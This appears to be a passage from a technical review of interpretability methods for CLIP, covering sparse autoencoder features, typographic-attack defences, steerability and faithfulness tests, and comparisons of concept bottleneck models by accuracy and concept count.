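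The results were stronger for typographic attacks, in which someone writes the name of a wrong class on an image. The team added such text to ImageNet images and looked for features that became more active, and for others pointing in similar directions. They found 495, about 1 per cent of all features. The table shows accuracy on attacked images, in per cent, with these features set to zero. Defense-Prefix, an existing method, trains an extra vector that goes before the class name.

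| Method | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| SAE features set to zero | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.7 points. I find this experiment the most convincing of the SAE experiments because the researchers added the cue themselves and knew what had changed. The features responded to the added writing, and removing them reduced the harm it caused. The same features would be a good place to look for the influence of the words printed on the strawberry box.

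### Whether features with good names are the ones that steer

A feature can have a clear name without affecting the output, and the reverse is also possible. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) measured both properties for 65,536 SAE features in the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14.

Their interpretability score comes from CLIP-Dissect, which compares a feature's activations over many images with CLIP's similarity between those images and each of 1,197 concept names. The feature gets the best-matching name, and the score is how well that name matches. To measure steerability, they gave a plain white image to LLaVA, which receives images through CLIP's encoder. They set one feature to a high value and asked for one word describing the picture. The steerability score is how close the answer is in meaning to the feature's name.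 The method of overwriting a feature comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*.

| | Below-average steerability | Above-average steerability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below-average interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| Above-average interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Just under 19 per cent of the features were above average in both interpretability and steerability. If the two scores were unrelated, we would expect about 17 per cent. Of the features with above-average interpretability, 49 per cent were also above average in steerability, compared with 41 per cent of the others. A good name is therefore a poor guide to whether a feature can control LLaVA's answer. The steerability score also depends on whether the name is right, so a feature that reliably makes LLaVA answer "fish" gets a low score if its name is "prey animal".

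Kulkarni and colleagues also checked how many concepts the SAE covered. Of the original 1,197 concepts, 96 per cent matched at least one feature, but coverage was only 73 and 55 per cent for two larger sets related to ImageNet. To fill the gaps, they built a concept bottleneck SAE (CB-SAE). They deleted the features with the lowest combined scores, kept about 30,000, and added units for concepts on a user's list that the SAE lacked. They trained the added units to match CLIP's similarity scores for the concept names and to help reconstruct the activations. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

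| Units | Interpretability | Steerability (white image) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| SAE features they deleted | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| SAE features they kept | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Whole CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.250 |

The whole CB-SAE scores almost the same as the features the team kept, so nearly all of the improvement in the averages comes from deleting the worst features. The new units add concepts that were missing, but their interpretability score is high partly because they were trained to match one CLIP model's similarities and the score measures agreement with another's. They could therefore reproduce CLIP's mistakes about attributes, as concept bottleneck models do.

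### How these experiments can mislead

An edit inside the network can produce activations that no photograph would. Joseph and colleagues set features to a strength of 150 because higher values made no further difference. They suggest that some of the scattered effects came from pushing the activations too far outside their normal range. Setting an SAE feature to zero is a milder change because most features are already zero for most images, but it can still create an unnatural combination, such as a beach without sand.

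When one component is removed, others may also compensate for it. The earlier study of single neurons in CLIP found that removing a neuron reveals little because of this compensation. Gandelsman and colleagues' experiment can't detect it, because the experiment changes only what each head adds directly to the embedding. Removing the heads while the network runs could have a smaller or larger effect than the experiment measured.

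A label can stay the same even without compensation. Suppose strawberry leads raspberry by 0.030, with two heads adding 0.020 each and everything else subtracting 0.010. Removing either head leaves a lead of 0.010, so the label stays the same, but removing both makes raspberry win. A researcher who removed one head at a time and counted changed labels would wrongly conclude that neither head mattered, but could avoid this mistake by measuring the lead.

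SAEs have the further problem that they don't fully reconstruct the activation. With PatchSAE, this lowered CLIP's accuracy even when every feature was left on. To avoid mixing the reconstruction error with the effect of the edit, one can change only the chosen feature's contribution:

$$v'=v+(z_k'-z_k)\,p_k ,$$

where $v$ is the original activation, $p_k$ the feature's direction, and $z_k$ and $z_k'$ its old and new strengths. This keeps the part of the activation that the SAE missed, but that part may contain some of the property that the researcher wanted to remove.

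Finally, steering a feature shows how it can affect CLIP's predictions, but not whether it contributed to the original one. Turning up the "dragon" feature could make CLIP label a strawberry "dragon", even if that feature was at zero in the original photograph and so added nothing to the original prediction. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that steering with SAE features raises CLIP's accuracy, including on ViT-L/14. This control is useful, but it doesn't show which features produced CLIP's unsteered predictions. Finding that out requires removing a feature that was active and measuring how the lead changes.

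### Changing the photograph

Editing the photograph would test attribute scores and internal features in the same way. Both explanations should concern the same decision. This is possible because the attribute classifier is linear in the image embedding, so one class's lead over another splits into contributions from heads or features, as it does in ordinary CLIP.

For "strawberry, because it has seeds", the test would go as follows. Make a copy of the photograph without the seeds. For both versions, record how much "has seeds" raises the score above the bare name, how active the feature named "seeds" is, and how far strawberry leads raspberry. Then repeat the comparison after editing an area of similar size elsewhere on the fruit. If only the first edit has an effect, the possible results are:

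| Attribute score or feature | Strawberry's lead | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The explanation passes this test |
| Falls | Stays the same | CLIP registers the seeds, but this decision doesn't depend on them |
| Stays the same | Falls | The decision depends on the seeds, but the score or feature doesn't track them |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The edit gives no support for the explanation |

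The attribute score and the feature could give different results for the same photograph, and this would show which one changes with the seeds. The size of the change also matters, because if an explanation attributes 0.004 of the lead to the seeds, removing them should lower the lead by about that much.

If editing an attribute doesn't change the label, an explanation that names that attribute could still be correct. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a classifier that relied on both hair colour and sex in photographs of faces. When only one was edited, the other still favoured the original class, and the decision changed about half the time.

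The editing software could also affect the result, because it fills the space left by a removed object with whatever its training makes likely there. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) tested this by removing the same objects with a second, very different editing model, which produced 1,306 new scenes. The paper still found a gap between how people and models describe scenes, which was its main finding.

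Researchers have run parts of this test separately. Yan and colleagues covered body parts and measured concept scores, while Klotz and colleagues edited bird attributes and measured SAE features. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) removes a concept from images of a class and measures how much the concept's importance to the classifier drops.

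*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the full test, but for models that answer questions in words. The researchers asked each model a question about a picture and then asked it to explain its answer. An image editor changed up to two visual details cited in the explanation, and software checked that the changes were mostly confined to the right area. The researchers then asked the question again. In one example, a model identified a racket and cited its strings as the reason. When the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

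A model passed if both its new answer and its new explanation fitted the edited picture. It could keep its answer if enough other evidence remained, such as a car's tyres and windscreen after its headlights were removed. Across 300 questions, the six models' average scores ranged from 0.44 for Gemma3-27B to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 1 is perfect. A language model judged the responses, and replacing it with another lowered Gemini's score to about 0.54. The test also used pictures and questions chosen for their sensitivity to such edits, so the scores may not apply to ordinary questions.

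Ding and colleagues don't treat passing the test as proof that an explanation describes the model's internal process, and they didn't measure any internal features. CLIP doesn't write explanations, so a version of the test for CLIP would edit properties from an attribute list or a list of named features, and would measure the gap between class scores instead of judging a written answer.

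## Comparisons of the two approaches on the same tasks

Researchers have yet to run the full photograph-editing test on both kinds of explanation. In most comparisons, they build one classifier from phrases that a language model wrote and another from features found inside a network, then measure which classifies more images correctly using a short list of concepts. The classifiers built from internal features have often done better, but they usually differed from the others in more than the source of their concepts.

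### Why accuracy needs a limit on concepts

Random words can serve as concepts for an accurate classifier, so accuracy alone can't show which source of concepts is better. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how this depends on the number of concepts. They replaced the concept layer with $k$ random directions and asked how closely a linear classifier on top could copy a classifier with weights $w$ that reads all $d$ activations directly. When $k$ is smaller than $d$, the average squared error of the best copy is at most

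$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. When $k$ reaches $d$, the error is zero. In a network with 512 activations, 256 meaningless concepts already halve the bound.

A fair comparison therefore has to control how many concepts each classifier uses. Srivastava and colleagues proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

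$$\text{NEC}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\#\{k: W_{ck}\neq 0\}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $W_{ck}$ is the weight of concept $k$ for class $c$. The limit has to apply during prediction, because showing only the top few concepts of a larger model misrepresents it. When the team deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, 49 per cent of Label-Free CBM's predictions and 81 per cent of LaBo's changed.

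The next table gives accuracy in per cent at an NEC of 5. The results in the first three columns are from a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, and those in the last are from a ResNet-18 already trained to recognise the 200 bird species in CUB.

| Concepts | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds | Birds, network trained on birds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random directions | 29.5 | 18.0 | 25.4 | 68.9 |
| LaBo | 44.8 | 24.3 | 42.0 | – |
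| Label-Free CBM | 56.5 | 52.9 | 31.4 | 53.5 |
| VLG-CBM | 65.7 | 59.7 | 60.4 | 75.8 |

With CLIP, random directions do worst on all three datasets, as expected. In the last column, however, they beat Label-Free CBM by 15 points. A network trained on these species probably groups its activations by species already, so almost any direction separates some of them. NEC also limits each class separately, and five weights for each of 200 species make 1,000 weights, enough to use all 512 random directions.

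VLG-CBM, the team's own method, starts with a language model's list of features for each class. It then uses Grounding DINO to detect those features in the training images, and drops any that are never detected. To save time, it checks each image only for the features listed for that image's class.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that checking each image only for the phrases listed for its class lets the concept labels reveal the class. If "yellow head" is listed for only one species, only pictures of that species can receive the label, so learning the label is nearly the same as learning the species. When they replaced the phrases with nonsense such as "bird pizza", VLG-CBM still came close to the original network's accuracy, using only one or two concepts per prediction. Limiting the number of concepts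 doesn't help if a single concept can identify the class. When Grounding DINO searched every image for every phrase, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random phrases.

### Counting the concepts behind a prediction

NEC has another drawback when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. De Santis and colleagues point out that a varied class may need more, though any single picture needs only a few. ImageNet's pineapples, for example, include peeled ones and ones growing in a field.

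Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), counts contributions instead of weights. For image $x$ and class $c$, the size of concept $k$'s contribution is $u_{ck}(x)=\lvert W_{ck}\,s_k(x)\rvert$, where $s_k(x)$ is the concept's score. If $u_{c(i)}(x)$ is the $i$-th largest of these, then for $N$ images

$$\text{NCC}_\tau=\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{x}\sum_{c}\min\Big\{n:\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}u_{c(i)}(x)\ \ge\ \tau\sum_{k}u_{ck}(x)\Big\}.$$

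De Santis and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95, so NCC is the average number of concepts needed to cover 95 per cent of the total contribution to a class score. Suppose the contributions to one score have sizes 4.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They add up to 8.0, and 95 per cent of that is 7.6. The largest four add up to only 7.5, so five concepts are needed. NEC would count all six. The two measures agree when $\tau$ is 1, unless a concept score is exactly zero.

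NCC measures how concisely one can explain a class score, but that explanation may not show why the class won. In the example, the omitted concept contributes 0.2, which could decide the result if another class trails by 0.1. The average also covers every class, so for a photograph of a bird, 199 of the 200 counts concern species the model didn't choose. De Santis and colleagues note that one can calculate NCC for the predicted class alone.

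Deleting concepts can show whether the highest-ranked ones matter. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model with 76.5 per cent accuracy on CUB still reached 72.6 per cent when it used only its top three concepts for each prediction, compared with 57.2 per cent when it used three random concepts that also contributed positively. Removing the top three reduced accuracy to 7.6 per cent, while removing random ones reduced it to 27.2 per cent. The final layer therefore relied on the top-ranked scores, but a concept with a nonsensical name such as "bird pizza" could pass the same test. Schmalwasser and colleagues add that concept scores can be wrong even when no class information leaks through them, so limiting the number of concepts can't guarantee that the names are right.

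### Concepts taken from a network's own features

De Santis and colleagues used NCC to test their method, the Mechanistic Concept Bottleneck Model (M-CBM). They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the network they want to explain, instead of asking a language model what might distinguish the classes. They then drop features that are almost never active and make little difference to the network's predictions.

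GPT-4.1 then names each remaining feature. It receives ten images that strongly activate the feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the second ten are chosen for their similarity to the first ten, which helps GPT-4.1 find a specific name. The team tells it not to use class names and merges features whose names mean almost the same thing.

The team doesn't trust these names enough to use the autoencoder's features as concept scores, so GPT-4.1 marks whether each named concept is present in up to about 1,000 images per concept. A new concept layer learns to predict those labels from the network's activations, and a sparse final layer then predicts the class. M-CBM therefore combines the two approaches. The network's features determine which concepts enter the model, but an outside model supplies their names and the labels used to train the concept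 layer.

The table gives results in per cent at an NCC of 5. For skin lesions, the figure is the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis, because some diagnoses are much more common than others. DN-CBM uses the CLIP features of Rao and colleagues directly and names each feature with its nearest word. The VLG-CBM row is for the version that looks for every phrase in every image.

| Classifier | Source of concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
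|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original network | none | 76.7 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| M-CBM, GPT-4.1 labels | network's features | 73.7 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| M-CBM, InternVL3.5 labels | network's features | 71.4 | 69.3 | 56.8 |
| VLG-CBM | language model | 69.1 | 64.6 | – |
| Label-Free CBM | language model | 58.1 | 64.3 | 62.2 |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP's features | 48.1 | 42.5 | 60.2 |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP's features | 38.2 | 39.9 | 46.7 |

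With GPT-4.1's labels, M-CBM beat both methods that use language-model lists. On ImageNet, it beat Label-Free CBM by 10 points. VLG-CBM has no ImageNet result because labelling every image for every phrase would have taken about 300 days on one GPU.

M-CBM's advantage over Label-Free CBM on birds was largest under the tightest NCC limit, at almost 16 points. Averaged over six limits from 5 to 30, accuracy was 74.2 per cent for M-CBM, 72.3 for VLG-CBM and 71.1 for Label-Free CBM, which reduces that advantage to about 3 points. We would expect this if the choice of concepts matters most when a model can use only a few.

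M-CBM also predicted its own concepts better than VLG-CBM predicted its own. For birds, M-CBM scored an image labelled with a concept higher than one without it 90 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for VLG-CBM. For the worst tenth of concepts, the figures were 79 and 46 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The gap was smaller for skin lesions, at 81 against 73 per cent. De Santis and colleagues found that the concept lists language models wrote for this dataset often included things no picture could show, such as "warm to the touch".

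### What else differed between the classifiers

These concept scores measure how well each method agrees with machine-made labels, which could be wrong. Each method was also tested on its own concepts, using its own labeller's answers. For M-CBM, about half of the images labelled for each concept activated the original feature. A layer that only recovered the feature would therefore score well, as long as GPT-4.1's labels roughly matched it.

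M-CBM's results depend heavily on the model that labels its features. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open model, and kept the same autoencoder, M-CBM's concept-prediction score for birds dropped from 90 to 74 per cent, which removed more than half of its lead over VLG-CBM. Its ImageNet accuracy dropped from 72.2 to 56.8 per cent, below Label-Free CBM's 62.2. InternVL3.5 gave many features generic or similar names, so merging reduced the ImageNet list from 2,648 concepts to 1,768.

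The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the concepts' source from the effect of how well they were named and labeled. That would require GPT-4.1 to label the language model's lists too, with the same number of images per concept. M-CBM stayed ahead on birds and skin lesions even with InternVL3.5, which is some evidence that its choice of concepts helped.

On CUB, GPT-4.1's labels agreed with the human labels 69.5 per cent of the time when it labelled images in grids of 25, the format that M-CBM uses, and 74.0 per cent when it labelled one image at a time. The human labels are noisy too, so these figures don't give GPT-4.1's exact error rate. Labelling one image at a time would have raised the cost for ImageNet from about $370 to $9,250.

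When GPT-4.1 labels new images, it is also given a grid of images that activate the feature. To test whether it was copying accidental patterns from the grid, the team replaced five of the 25 reference images with images of a different attribute. GPT-4.1 wrongly labelled 23.2 per cent of new images with that other attribute, compared with 19.8 per cent of ordinary negative images, a difference that could easily be chance. It seems to have relied more on the concept's name than on the accidental content of the grid. That makes the labels more meaningful, but if a feature is badly named, the resulting concept will match the name and not the feature.

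DN-CBM takes its concepts directly from a sparse autoencoder, but its poor results may not be due to its use of internal features. In the bird test, it used CLIP, while the other methods used a ResNet-18 trained on those species. DN-CBM also had no labels to correct its concept names. In the examples that De Santis and colleagues show, it classified a great grey shrike as a flycatcher and listed "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea". For a melanoma that it diagnosed correctly, the top words were "magnesium" and "ted".

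DN-CBM compares better with Label-Free CBM when the limit is looser. Averaged over the six limits, the larger DN-CBM model reached 70.0 per cent on ImageNet, slightly above Label-Free CBM's 69.1. Bad feature names can't explain DN-CBM's low accuracy, because its final layer doesn't use the names. The more likely causes are that it uses a different network and that its features are general-purpose, so it needs many of them to identify a bird.

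De Santis and colleagues repeated their nonsense test on M-CBM, using GPT-4.1 to label images for phrases such as "bird pizza". At an NCC of 3 to 5, M-CBM's real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words or VLG-CBM's concepts. From an NCC of about 10, real and random concepts gave similar accuracy. Even at low NCC, random words did much better than chance. They acknowledge that NCC doesn't eliminate leakage and that there is still no systematic way to check whether a concept score follows the intended property or something correlated with it.

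### A comparison that uses CLIP throughout

M-CBM's main results are explanations of networks other than CLIP. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) compares the two sources of concepts on CLIP itself, using a method called PCBM-ReD.

PCBM-ReD trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and collects the 20 images that most activate each feature. A vision-language model describes each image without naming its class. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then proposes ten phrases for what the descriptions have in common and scores them from 1 to 10 for how visible and useful they are. PCBM-ReD keeps the phrases that score above 6 and builds a list from them, each time adding the phrase that most improves the reconstruction of the image embeddings.

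PCBM-ReD approximates an image's embedding as a weighted sum of the phrases' text embeddings, much as SpLiCE does with single words. It discards the part the phrases can't reproduce and trains a linear classifier on the rest. This produces a concept bottleneck model whose concept scores are the phrases' weights.

PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97 per cent accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 85.72 for LaBo and 87.38 for a linear probe on CLIP. With few training images, it beat LaBo by about 5 points on average. However, PCBM-ReD uses at least 650 phrases for each image, and this version of CLIP has embeddings of only 768 numbers, so even meaningless phrases could reproduce most of an embedding. The embeddings rebuilt from the phrases gave almost the same zero-shot accuracy as the originals, 69.73 against 69.69 per cent, as we would expect if very little was lost.

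The explanations show only the top three of these phrases. For a Tibetan terrier, they were "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", "an animal with a black-tipped tail" and "a black dog with a short snout". Hundreds of other phrases also contribute, so these three may account for little of the prediction.

Gong and colleagues also tested how the source of the concepts affects accuracy. They gave their selection procedure three pools of phrases: their own, a language model's list, and common concepts from the dictionary WordNet. At the same list lengths, their own phrases gave the highest average accuracy on CUB and two sets of everyday objects. This is a fairer test than the one against LaBo, since only the pool changed. But their pool also drew on descriptions of training images, and Gare and colleagues had already shown that using images to choose attributes improves accuracy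 even without a sparse autoencoder.

The other experiment used CLIP to classify images with phrases derived from a different image encoder's features. Accuracy fell, even though the phrases still described real images. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from matching the concepts to what CLIP represents. Accuracy doesn't measure whether phrases from CLIP's own encoder also describe its individual predictions better, which would be useful to know.

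Gong and colleagues also compared several concept models on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. On birds, DN-CBM reached 68.4 per cent, VLG-CBM 66.0 and Label-Free CBM 62.4, which reverses the order in M-CBM's tests. The reversal shows how much the ranking depends on the network and on the limit on the number of concepts. The models in this comparison had no common limit, so DN-CBM's lead doesn't show that its concepts are better.

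### Human ratings and the removal of shortcuts

Gong and colleagues asked 39 volunteers to judge explanations of correct predictions. Each volunteer saw ten images with explanations from two of three methods: PCBM-ReD, PCBM-ReD without the DeepSeek-V3 scores, and LaBo. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the phrases were visually identifiable, whether they "faithfully describe the image", and whether they had a clear causal relationship to the prediction.

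The full version of PCBM-ReD received the best ratings overall, and the differences between methods were statistically significant. The survey's explanation for a foxglove shows why language-model lists can fare badly. Its three phrases were "is also known as the hollyhock", "used in medicinal teas and tinctures" and "beautiful deep pink color". However, LaBo did better than PCBM-ReD on food. Gong and colleagues suggest that vision-language models have difficulty describing a cooked dish without naming it, while a language model can list its ingredients.

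These ratings measure plausibility. In the survey, "faithfully" meant that the words fitted the picture, and the volunteers couldn't see what caused the prediction. In an earlier survey by Srivastava and colleagues, online workers slightly preferred VLG-CBM's explanations to Label-Free CBM's (3.33 on a scale where 3 meant no preference), but they couldn't have known that the labels behind VLG-CBM's explanations revealed the class.

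The filtering step that raised PCBM-ReD's ratings may have made its explanations less faithful. Gong and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to avoid "shortcut features such as unrelated background". If CLIP recognises a waterbird partly by the water, the sparse autoencoder might find a feature for water, and the filter would then delete the phrase for it. But information about the water would remain in CLIP's embedding, and the reconstruction can reproduce much of it by changing the weights of the 650 other phrases, such as those about beaks and plumage. The classifier would then still use the background without the explanation mentioning it.

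Gong and colleagues did not test for this risk. One could check by replacing the background of a photograph and seeing whether the contributions of the bird phrases change. The filter is reasonable for building a classifier with sensible concepts, but an audit of CLIP for shortcuts should include the phrases that the filter deletes.

### Matching parts of a picture to attributes

Sammani and Deligiannis (2024) made a different kind of comparison in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*. They looked for agreement between what CLIP's image encoder represents and what its text encoder associates with the class, using 13 CLIP-style models and without training a new classifier.

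The method first groups image patches with similar features and separates the main object from the rest. It then divides the object into up to five parts, such as a dog's ears or snout. To name each part, it draws a red circle around the part, blurs or greys out the surroundings, and uses CLIP to compare the result with 4,229 attribute phrases from GPT-3.5. A matching procedure discourages different parts from receiving the same phrase. The method also finds the phrases closest to the name of the predicted class. Phrases found for both the image and the class name are the "mutual" concepts. For a cello, these included "strings stretched across the head" and "a sound hole".

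An attribute that appears both in GPT-3.5's list for the class and among the features inside the model has more support than one that appears only in the list. But the name of each part is still chosen using CLIP's similarity scores, so the names share the weaknesses of those scores.

Sammani and Deligiannis measure the overlap for whole models by calculating the mutual information between the two lists as they remove phrases from the image side, starting with the most important. Among seven vision transformers, the area under the resulting curve rose from 3.6 to 4.6 as zero-shot accuracy rose from 61.7 to 76.2 per cent. The relationship did not hold across types of network, as a ConvNeXt model with 71.2 per cent accuracy scored only 3.2.

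There is also a problem with the formula. If the lists have $L_v$ and $L_t$ phrases and share $m$ of them, the version in the main text works out as

$$\log L_v+\log L_t-\log m,$$

which gets smaller as the lists share more phrases. The appendix ends with a plus sign in place of the minus, which would reverse this. It isn't clear which version produced the published values, so the trend is weak evidence that better models have more attributes in common between their encoders.

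### The closest thing to a shared faithfulness test

Sammani and Deligiannis also compared several explanations of the same CLIP features, all using the same attribute phrases. They ranked the concepts in each explanation, blurred the corresponding image regions one after another, and recorded how CLIP's score for the predicted class fell. In this "deletion" test, a lower value means the score fell faster. The "insertion" test starts with a blurred image and restores the regions, so a higher value is better.

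| Explanation | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Concept bottleneck trained on CLIP's features | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Same, with each patch assigned to one concept | 3.15 | 3.36 |
| Activation maps of single neurons | 2.92 | 3.11 |
| Grouped patches, no training | 2.42 | 3.12 |

The grouped patches did best on deletion and the trained bottleneck did best on insertion, so the ranking depends on the test. The size of the regions may also affect the result. Together, the grouped patches cover most of the main object, while the neuron maps keep only the most active areas. Blurring more of an object should lower the score more, however good the explanation is.

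The tests also provide little evidence about the words. The phrases help determine the order in which regions are blurred, but changing "long snout" to "short snout" would not change the blurring itself. Every explanation used GPT-3.5's phrases, so the table compares ways of finding regions rather than external words with internal features.

Sammani and Deligiannis raise a more basic objection to most of the comparisons in this section. A classifier trained on concept scores has its own decision rule, so its weights explain that classifier rather than CLIP's original zero-shot prediction. This applies to the main results for M-CBM and PCBM-ReD. PCBM-ReD's zero-shot version is an exception because it keeps CLIP's class vectors and changes only the image embedding. With its 650 phrases, that change is very small.

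No published study appears to have scored attribute prompts and internal features for faithfulness on the same frozen CLIP model. A modified deletion test could make this comparison. It would delete image regions of equal size for both methods, use random phrases and random features as controls, and measure the class's lead over the runner-up instead of its score alone.

### Where attribute lists have the advantage

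Attribute lists take much less money and work to produce than features from inside the model. For ImageNet, they require about 1,000 short questions to a language model and no training. The language model doesn't need to be expensive. When Sammani and Deligiannis replaced GPT-3.5's lists with GPT-4o's, zero-shot accuracy for one version of CLIP rose only from 67.9 to 68.4 per cent. M-CBM needed over $400 of GPT-4.1 calls for ImageNet and several hours to train each part. Its team also had to adjust the autoencoder for each dataset and inspect its features by hand.

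Attribute prompts also work without access to a model's activations. They require only the similarity between an image and a text, which a company could provide without releasing the model. Training a sparse autoencoder requires at least the embeddings of many images, and studying a middle layer requires access to the network.

Attribute prompts also let the user choose the vocabulary. A doctor can type the name of a sign and get a score immediately, although that score still needs testing. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) aims to bring the same freedom to trained classifiers by letting users replace GPT-3's concepts with lists from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder may not have a feature for the sign the doctor wants, although M-CBM happened to find "blue-white veil", a sign of melanoma, among its concepts for skin lesions. Adding a missing concept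 to an autoencoder takes more work than typing a phrase, since Kulkarni and colleagues had to train a new unit for each one.
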